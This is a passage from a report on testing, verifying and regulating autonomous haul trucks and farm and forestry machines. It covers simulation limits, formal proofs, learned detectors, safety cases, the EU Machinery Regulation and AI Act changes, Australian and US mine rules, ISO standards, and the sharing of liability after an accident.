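Engineers therefore need to repeat some of the simulated tests on the real machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris that its developers checked against 20 requirements, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. The limitations of the physical hardware caused problems with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Similarly, a truck's brakes may respond later than they do in simulation, or real dust may scatter a laser beam differently. If the simulated and physical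 results disagree, engineers should correct the simulator before they rely on its other results.

Open-pit mines are particularly hard to simulate convincingly. Teng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scenarios Engineering driven Autonomous Transportation in Open-Pit Mines*, attribute part of the difficulty to the way trucks interact with shovels and excavators. They propose combining synthetic scenes, tests in the real mine and certificates from an outside organisation, but report no test results. They also want the certificates to be "non-perishable", perhaps preserved on a blockchain. A permanent record is sensible, but the certificate's findings about the truck may be out of date as soon as the mine builds a new ramp.

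### What a proof covers

Formal verification can establish things that no amount of testing can. Suppose engineers want to prove that the control system never assigns two trucks the same stretch of road. If 25 trucks can each be on any of 200 stretches, there are about 10^57 combinations of positions, far too many to test. Instead of checking each one, the engineers can show that the property holds at the start and that no action by the control system can break it, so it holds for any number of trucks.

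A proof covers a mathematical model of the software, under stated assumptions. One assumption might be that trucks stay within their assigned paths. The 2019 collision at Jimblebar, where a truck slid on a wet road, would not have disproved such a proof, because the slide broke that assumption. Engineers should list the assumptions behind each proof and make someone responsible for checking each one at the mine.

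Writing requirements in a formal language is useful even if nobody completes a proof. A program that checks them for consistency could flag that a requirement to stay 20 metres from an obstacle conflicts with one to start braking at 20 metres.

It is usually easier to prove things about written rules than about learned models, though learned models cope better with large and complicated tasks, as Farrell and colleagues note. For a neural network, a proof typically shows that small changes to one image won't change how the network classifies it. This is a useful check against odd behaviour, such as the network missing a person because a few pixels changed. But a proof for an image of a worker in an orange vest doesn't cover a worker in a muddy grey raincoat, because the difference is too large. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*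 (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strictest proofs also become impractical for large networks and detailed images.

### Why learned components are harder to verify

Testers normally check software against its specification, but a model that recognises people has no complete specification, only labelled examples. They can check that the model's output matches the labels, but not that the examples include every kind of person and posture a truck will encounter.

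The test data may also contain the wrong mixture of conditions. Reliability engineers use the term operational profile for how often each condition occurs in real use. If condition *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of encounters and the model misses a fraction *m*ᵢ of people in it, then

overall miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in clear air and 5% in dust. If 2% of the test images are dusty, its overall miss rate in the test is about 0.2%. At a mine where 20% of encounters happen in dust, it misses about 1.1%, more than five times as many. The test result was accurate for its own images, and the detector performs just as well in each condition at the mine, but its overall miss rate is higher there because more of the encounters happen in dust.

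Dong and colleagues developed a method that combines the operational profile with evidence of how easily small changes to an input cause errors. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Testing based on the operational profile is established practice for conventional software, but they described it as at an early stage for machine learning. At a mine, the profile changes with the seasons and the depth of the pit, so mine staff would have to keep measuring it.

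There is also no agreed measure of when testing is complete. For conventional software, testers can measure what share of the program's branches their tests have run. But a neural network performs almost the same calculations for every image, so a test with a single photograph can run nearly all of its code. Researchers have proposed other measures, including ones based on how typical each input is, but a high score on them doesn't establish that a truck will detect people.

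### Six limits of the existing methods

The six problem areas de Koning lists for highly automated machines come from de Koning and Ghabcheloo's *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery* (2023), which treats them as limits on showing that a machine meets European machine-safety rules. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Area | Example on a haul truck | Why it is hard to show conformity |
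|---|---|---|
| Run-time failures | Mud covers a camera halfway through a shift | Tests before release used a clean lens |
| Algorithmic failures | The software classifies a person as dust | No component has broken |
| Complex architecture | The planner and its monitor use the same position data | One error can defeat both |
| Behaviour derived from data | The truck has learned mainly from dry roads | There is no full specification to test against |
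| Quality of integration | The radar and the brake controller use slightly different clocks | Each passes its own tests |
| Limits of formal verification | A proof assumes more grip than the ramp has | The proof is valid, but not for that ramp |

Manufacturers recognise at least some of these difficulties. *An exploratory study of software* (2023) reports interviews with 16 software professionals at 13 companies in the heavy-machinery business. The main problems it identified included the functional safety of autonomous machines and the lack of established software standards.

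How serious each area is depends on the machine. A haul truck that follows mapped roads and uses simple size thresholds derives little of its behaviour from data, but it may have serious integration problems because it depends on a radio network, a control system and the equipment in other vehicles. The algorithmic and data problems are much larger for a forestry machine that has to recognise people among trees.

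### Staged release with a safety driver

In a staged release, the mine tests the real trucks on its own roads. It starts in one area under easy conditions, with a safety driver in the cab who can take over, and expands only after the trucks pass a milestone. EACON's project at a gold mine in Western Australia followed this pattern.

Tests usually cover few hours. Ten trucks working 500 hours a month for three months gather 15,000 hours. Even if nothing goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 200 per million hours, far above the target.

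But the trial can quickly show that a truck isn't ready. Suppose the drivers take over 12 times in those three months, and engineers conclude from the recorded data that two of those events would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't acted. The estimated rate is then 133 collisions per million hours, and the mine's managers learn this before anyone is hurt. The engineers' conclusion is partly guesswork, so it should come from people who don't depend on the project's success.

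A safety driver also changes the conditions of the test. The driver may notice a wet patch and report it, which protects the other trucks as well. When the drivers leave, the mine loses those reports, so a good record with drivers aboard doesn't show how the trucks will perform without them. One remedy is to have drivers keep a separate log of everything they noticed that the truck failed to detect. The mine can then find another way to detect those things before it removes the drivers.

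### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for such arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the trucks are safe enough to work without drivers in the north pit". That claim is then broken down until evidence can directly support or refute each part.

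The most useful part of their approach is the *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a test in which the truck hit the dummy. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim, for example because all the tests took place on dry ground. Part of a case for a haul-truck fleet might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt | Possible answer |
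|---|---|---|---|
| Two trucks never share a stretch of road | Proof about the control system | A truck can slide out of its stretch | Speed limits based on measured friction |
| Trucks stop for people on foot | 300 staged encounters | All of them took place in daylight | Night tests, or no work at night |
| Every manned vehicle in the zone appears on the map | Checks at the gate | A transmitter can fail inside the zone | Trucks stop when a vehicle's signal disappears |
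| The digital roads match the ground | A survey when the pit opened | The roads have moved since | A new check before each road's release |

Some safety measures create new claims that need evidence. If trucks stop whenever they lose a signal, for instance, someone has to show that they can stop safely on a ramp and won't start again too soon.

A safety case doesn't produce new evidence, and a company that wants to remove its drivers has an incentive to write a persuasive one. The defeaters help only if somebody looks hard for them. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where outside experts challenged their templates, and a mine could do the same with its own case. It is harder to calculate how much confidence remains, which they describe as a research topic. They expect people will often have to judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

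The safety case also has to be updated as the mine changes. SUCCESS connected its safety arguments to data from the simulated quarry, so that software could detect when the site no longer matched the assumptions and update the argument. At a mine, if friction on a ramp measured below the assumed value, the software could close the ramp to the trucks until someone had dealt with the problem. This would be better than a safety case that is written once and never updated. But the software should only be able to tighten the limits, because if it could also relax claims that the trucks had failed to meet, the safety case would end up permitting whatever the trucks did.

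### Does a narrow operating domain solve the problem?

Supporters of automation can reply that much of this difficulty comes from treating a haul truck like a car that might have to drive anywhere. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) argues that engineers can't fully determine an autonomous machine's behaviour in advance, because it adapts to its surroundings. But a truck that follows a mapped road inside a closed area adapts very little. If the area is small enough and the truck slow enough, engineers can test most of what could happen.

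SafeAI's proving ground is an example of such a domain. The truck works on loose gravel inside a geofenced area, between 8 am and 5 pm, at no more than 24 km/h. The domain excludes icy, flooded and muddy surfaces, as well as people in the truck's path. Slowing from 40 to 24 km/h cuts the braking distance by almost two-thirds. SafeAI starts with the tightest boundary and widens it as the truck passes milestones.

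The reply is largely right where a mine can keep everyone out. An underground loader in a closed section doesn't need to recognise a person in dust if the barriers work and someone has checked that the section is empty. Both conditions are much easier to verify than the loader's ability to recognise people. The lack of reported injuries from semi-autonomous loaders fits this argument.

It is weaker for a busy open pit, partly because conditions in the domain can change while the truck is working. SafeAI's truck is allowed to work in rain whenever driven trucks are, but not in mud. Rain can change a road before anyone reacts, as it did at Jimblebar. Tests for a dry-weather domain don't cover the minutes between the road becoming wet and the trucks slowing down, so the mine would have to test that transition too.

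Low speed and restricted access don't guarantee that the domain's assumptions hold, either. The bulldozer that hit an excavator at Wilpinjong was moving slowly inside an exclusion zone, but the excavator wasn't transmitting its position. Years of testing with excavators that did transmit might not have revealed this danger.

A narrow domain also reduces production. A trip at 24 km/h takes two-thirds longer than one at 40. A truck that works only from 8 to 5 can work at most 3,285 hours a year, so a fleet of 100 would need about nine years to gather 3 million hours, instead of five. Mines usually haul around the clock, so they have a strong reason to add the night shift, then the wet season, then a second pit. Each extension needs its own evidence, because the clean record comes from easier conditions. The approach works if the mine is willing to stop at a milestone the trucks haven't passed,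 even when the rest of the operation is waiting for them.

On farms and in forests, the operator often can't keep the public out of the area where the machine works. KAN (2025), the German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, therefore wants driverless farm machines to detect children and people with impaired abilities as well as workers. A tractor can go slowly and stay inside one field, which makes its route and braking easier to test. But the manufacturer can't assume that only trained adults will be there, so the tests have to include a small child sitting in the crop. For forestry, *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) found no specific standards for relying on complex sensors and AI in safety-critical functions.

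## What do laws and standards require of a machine that decides for itself?

European law puts most of the duties on the manufacturer, who has to design a safe machine before selling it. Australian mining regulators concentrate on the mine operator, who has to protect people whatever equipment the mine uses. Both approaches depend on technical standards, which turn a broad duty such as detecting people into requirements that engineers can design for and test. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but following a recognised one is usually the simplest way to show that a machine complies.

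### The EU's new machinery regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers many machines, including haul trucks, loaders, excavators and tree harvesters. It excludes farm and forestry tractors that have their own approval law, but covers machinery mounted on them. A driverless tractor and the sprayer mounted on it can therefore fall under different laws.

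The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. As in ISO 17757, the definition doesn't depend on who chooses the destination. The table compares some of the main requirements with incidents described earlier. The real incidents happened in Australia, where the regulation doesn't apply, but they show what each requirement could achieve.

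| Requirement | Where it would have mattered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Losing or regaining a connection must not create a hazard or start the machine unexpectedly | The truck at Goonyella that reversed into an excavator when its link came back | How the machine establishes that nobody has approached |
| The machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment | The bulldozer at Wilpinjong that hit an excavator inside an exclusion zone | Whether the assessment allows for people who work inside the zone |
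| It must brake safely in all the ground, speed and slope conditions "allowed for" | The overwatered ramp in 2017 | Who keeps the machine within those conditions |
| Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazard | The two stranded trucks that drove off in 2019 | Which errors the designers foresee |
| The risk assessment must cover machines that work together as one system | The simulated haulers that collided at Volvo's quarry | Who assesses a fleet from several manufacturers |

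The braking requirement covers only the conditions a truck is "allowed for", so a manufacturer can legitimately meet it by approving the truck for dry roads only. Safety on a wet ramp then depends on the quarry operator noticing that the ramp is wet.

The requirements are mandatory, though if current technology can't achieve an objective, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. This is realistic for tasks like detecting a person in thick dust, but it leaves room to argue about how good the detector has to be.

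### What a supervisor may order

Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a supervisory function, a device through which a person receives information and alerts and can give orders. The only orders it may allow are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, so a supervisor could not use it to steer a truck around a rock and carry on hauling. Remote driving has separate requirements.

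Even these orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself while following an order. If a supervisor tells a loader to start when somebody is standing behind it, the loader must still protect that person. This is probably the most useful rule in the regulation, because designers can't rely on a supervisor's quick reaction as the main protection.

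The rules for restarting are less satisfactory. A machine in automatic mode may resume by itself after a stop if this doesn't create a hazard, but a supervisor who restarts it must have a view of the area. A manufacturer with poor cameras might therefore be tempted to choose the worse design and let the machine resume by itself.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, but the surveillance is described as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch the whole time. It is less clear whether the function counts as active when a weeding robot works at night while the farmer sleeps with a phone beside the bed. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes "the possibility to have a supervisor", which suggests that its members don't expect every machine to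 need one.

### When does a learned component need outside assessment?

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The European Union's machinery regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to take part in assessing safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. When such a system is built into a machine, the requirement applies only to that system, not to the whole machine. The regulation reserves these stricter procedures for products that present a serious risk and have a further problem, such as a lack of standards or uncertain methods for assessing the risk.

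But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning while a truck works. It is less clear whether it covers one that developers trained on a million images and then froze before sale. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen model doesn't evolve, but its behaviour still came from data instead of written rules, which causes most of the difficulty in assessing it. A frozen detector of people might still fall under a separate category for protective devices that detect people, where the procedures can be lighter.

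The rules on learning during operation are clearer. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A truck would break this rule if it learned to ignore small sensor returns because most were dust, and as a result began to ignore people. The manufacturer must also keep machines with self-evolving behaviour within their defined task and movement space. When assessing the risks, the manufacturer must anticipate how that behaviour will evolve.

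A learned planner that chooses a truck's path might not need outside assessment, even though a bad choice could kill someone, because the stricter procedures apply to components that ensure a safety function and the planner's purpose is to drive. The manufacturer's general duty to prevent hazards from errors in control logic still covers the planner. Leaving the planner without outside assessment can be reasonable if a separate monitor with written rules checks every path. But if the monitor relies on a learned detector to find people, the detector is helping to ensure a safety function and needs to be assessed as such.

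The software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the machine must keep the data for a year. A separate log of safety-software versions must cover five years. The regulation allows both records to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies, so a mine that wants them for its own accident investigations may need to arrange access when it buys the machine.

### What changed in July 2026

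The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied alongside the machinery regulation. A manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component could have faced both sets of duties, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The EU's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has largely removed the overlap. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later.

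An amendment to the AI Act moves machinery from Section A to Section B of one of the Act's annexes. In practice, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will become part of the machinery regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a publication by the French occupational-safety organisation Eurogip. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act.

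Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that workers can die if it fails. It calls for strong requirements for tracing failures and for effective human oversight. Moving the rules to the machinery regulation doesn't have to weaken these requirements, because lawmakers can write equivalent ones there. Whether protection falls will depend on what they write and when it takes effect.

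The amendment also narrows what the AI Act itself counts as a safety component. Whether a system qualifies depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and software intended solely for automation or better performance is excluded. This creates the same difficulty as with the learned planner, because software can endanger people whatever its official purpose.

### Duties on the mine in Australia

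A mine can buy a compliant truck and still use it unsafely, for example by sending it down a wet ramp. The Australian guidance addresses this risk more directly because most of its duties fall on the mine and continue for as long as the trucks are in use.

Under the 2015 code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, companies were to submit a project management plan before introducing automation. Automating an existing mine counted as a substantial change, so the mine had to add to its existing plan. The plan covered the limits of the system, the layout of autonomous and other areas, commissioning, training, and how the mine would investigate failures. The code called for safety at least as good as in a manned operation, even when the system lost communications.

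A mine may depart from the code if its own method is at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. The code's list of potential risks includes failing to turn a virtual intersection into a real one on the ground, which happened before the 2014 collision at Jimblebar, and restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate awareness of its surroundings. After 2015, therefore, a mine could hardly claim that either hazard was unforeseeable.

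The code also recommends reporting uncontrolled movements and failures to stop on command, but not a truck's failure to start when the control room tells it to. Western Australia has since replaced the 1994 mine-safety act the code was based on, so the code's references to its sections are out of date.

The New South Wales Resources Regulator's 2020 guideline starts from the general duty in the state's work safety law that a business must protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator does not accept an increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for automating. Mines should identify critical controls, meaning those whose failure would greatly increase the risk, and check regularly that they work. They also have to review their controls before any change. The regulator warns against expanding the use of autonomous machines without reassessing the risks,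 because existing controls may weaken as the operation grows.

The "reasonably practicable" test is flexible enough to cover a pit that changes every week. Its weakness is that the operator is the first to judge what is reasonably practicable at its own mine, as Wilpinjong's operator did when it ruled out collision avoidance before the accident.

### A different approach in the United States

US mine-safety law also puts the main duty on the mine operator. A federal rule published in December 2023 requires operators of surface mines to have a written safety program for mobile equipment. They must identify hazards, train miners and evaluate new technology that could improve safety. The rule doesn't specify how reliably a driverless truck must detect a person.

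California's much more specific rule for farms requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment moving under its own power, with a narrow exception for slow machines guided by a furrow. In 2022 the state's workplace-safety standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to relax the rule. Under the rule as it stood then, a farmer could not normally run a driverless tractor in California, however good its sensors were.

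A rule that requires an operator in the tractor is easy for an inspector to enforce, and the operator may notice a hazard that the software misses. But the operator is also exposed to rollovers and chemicals, and may stop paying attention after hours in a tractor that steers itself. A performance requirement would suit a good driverless tractor better, if regulators had a trusted way to test whether the tractor met it.

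### Standards for mines and farms

ISO 17757 is the main international standard for autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving. According to BSI, the British standards body, it sets safety requirements for the machines and for the hardware, software and infrastructure that support them, and gives guidance on safe use throughout their lives. It therefore covers the radio network and control system as well as the truck. Many of its provisions can also apply to other autonomous machines on a worksite.

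The standard's scope includes software but doesn't single out learned components. The 2019 edition, which the NSW Resources Regulator quotes, defines a perception system as one whose sensors detect, locate and recognise a feature of interest. A fixed size threshold and a neural network could both be part of such a system, but they need very different tests. A manufacturer that uses a neural network should therefore support its claims with further evidence, for example in a safety case.

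ISO 18497 is the agricultural counterpart. Its 2018 edition covered highly automated farm machines but still required manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks. In 2024 ISO replaced it with a four-part standard on design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verification and validation. These topics suit a field better than factory rules do, but manufacturers still have to work out how much protection each machine needs.

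### A robot in a kiwifruit orchard

A New Zealand project shows how engineers can do this when no specific standard fits. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) describes a robot that drives along orchard rows carrying equipment that picks fruit or sprays pollen. It weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and travels at up to 3 metres per second.

No established standard covered such a robot during the project, so the developers reviewed the standards for automated vehicles in factories and warehouses. They concluded that existing industrial-vehicle safety systems could not cope with the varied conditions in an orchard, where the ground may be muddy, branches hang down and weeds grow up to 0.8 metres high. They turned to ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions.

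The standard uses three questions to determine how reliable a safety function has to be:

- How serious could the injury be?
- How often are people exposed to the hazard?
- Can they avoid it?

The answers determine a Performance Level from *a*, the least demanding, to *e*, the most. For tests with trained staff, Bell rated the possible injury as serious and exposure as frequent, but judged that people could avoid the hazard under certain conditions, which gave level *d*. In commercial use, untrained and curious people might approach the robot without knowing how it would behave. Bell judged that they could scarcely avoid the hazard, which raised the required level to *e*.

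Level *d* corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and *e* to fewer than one per 10 million. Only the people around the robot had changed, so Bell suggested limiting people's exposure to it in commercial use, which would lower the required level. The robot could also log every person it detected, so its owners could check whether the risk assessment had assumed too few encounters.

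Bell proposed reaching such levels with several different sensors in independent channels that check each other. An earlier research system for autonomous tractors used LiDAR in every channel, so a single LiDAR fault could disable them all.

The most reliable detector Bell tested picked out the reflective strips on high-visibility vests in LiDAR data. It found every vest within 4 metres and raised no false alarms. But at top speed, with an assumed one-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.40, the robot needs about 4.1 metres to stop on level ground. On the project's steepest permitted slope, 20 degrees, it would need more than 16 metres. To stop in time, it would have to drive more slowly or detect people from farther away.

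The vest detector also works only for people who wear vests, mostly trained workers, while the stricter requirement arose because of untrained visitors. ISO 13849-1 helped establish how much protection was necessary, but it didn't supply a detector that could provide it.

### One wrong decision and five responsible parties

Suppose a quarry in the EU hires a company in 2028 to convert an old truck to run without a driver. The truck stops at a cloud of dust and alerts its supervisor, who sees only dust on the screen and orders it to continue. The truck's learned detector classifies a worker inside the cloud as dust, and the truck hits the worker.

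| Party | Main duty | What an investigator would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Original manufacturer | To have built a safe driven truck | Whether one of its parts, such as a brake, failed |
| Converter | Probably the manufacturer's duties for the conversion | Why the truck accepted the order when the supervisor could not see the area |
| Detector supplier | To have its product assessed, if sold separately as a safety component | Whether the tests included people in dust |
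| Quarry | To protect its workers under national law | Why someone was on foot there, and whether the dust exceeded the truck's approved limits |
| Supervisor | To follow training and procedures | What the screen displayed, and how many other machines needed attention |

The converter's legal duties depend on whether the conversion is a "substantial modification". In European Union law, this means a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require certain new protective measures, such as protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Removing the driver from an old truck would very likely qualify, so if the quarry converted the truck itself, it would very likely have the duties of both manufacturer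 and employer.

An "autonomous-ready" truck is a harder case because its manufacturer planned for somebody to remove the driver, so the conversion might not count as a substantial modification. The manufacturer, converter and quarry should agree in writing who assesses the finished truck, since each could otherwise assume another had done it.

The supervisor's order wouldn't excuse the converter, even though it led to the accident. Mistaking a dust cloud for an empty road is a foreseeable error, and the truck should have protected the worker despite the order. The supervisor would be more clearly at fault for deliberately bypassing a working safeguard.

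If the accident happened in Western Australia or New South Wales, the inquiry would focus more on the mine. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum could treat the converter as a "system builder", which has its own duties. But if the supplier had warned that the detector was unreliable in dust, the mine would have to explain why it let people walk there.

On a farm, one person may be the employer, the site operator and the supervisor. A farmer who buys a weeding robot and uses it as instructed can expect the manufacturer to have addressed the risk to people in the field. If the farmer covers a sensor because it keeps stopping the robot for tall weeds, the farmer takes on part of the responsibility for that risk, though the manufacturer should have expected someone to try this.

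### Missing standards and missing people

Manufacturers complain that the new European duties have arrived before the standards that would explain how to meet them. De Koning wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear which standards a highly automated machine should follow, and how far, to comply with the machinery regulation. She argued that the wider requirements had in some ways made it harder to make machines safer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that manufacturers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act until machinery had its own, but would still need a risk assessment based on current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

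The complaint is fair, especially for small companies. A machine built to an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply, while a manufacturer that writes its own argument for compliance has to defend every choice. But waiting for complete standards would leave machines already in use under older rules. The kiwifruit project also shows that a general standard can expose a problem before a product goes on sale, even if the standard can't solve it.

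Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, argue that the guidance covers the machine in detail but neglects the people who supervise, repair and work around it. This criticism is partly true of the Western Australian code. The code has a chapter on training and supervision and mentions how people respond to warnings, but it explicitly doesn't apply to remote operations centres. A mine still has a general duty to the people who work in these centres, but the code gives no specific advice about their workload or breaks.

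The machinery regulation does more for supervisors. It requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and mental stress, avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and ensure that a machine with self-evolving behaviour communicates its planned actions comprehensibly. A workstation where one person must watch 12 camera pictures for a whole shift would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. De Koning welcomes the attention to operators' well-being but wants more research on how years of supervision affect them.

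Even so, these are design requirements, and a mine can still assign 25 trucks to a person whose screen the manufacturer designed well for supervising five. Neither the regulation nor the two Australian documents sets a maximum number of machines per supervisor.
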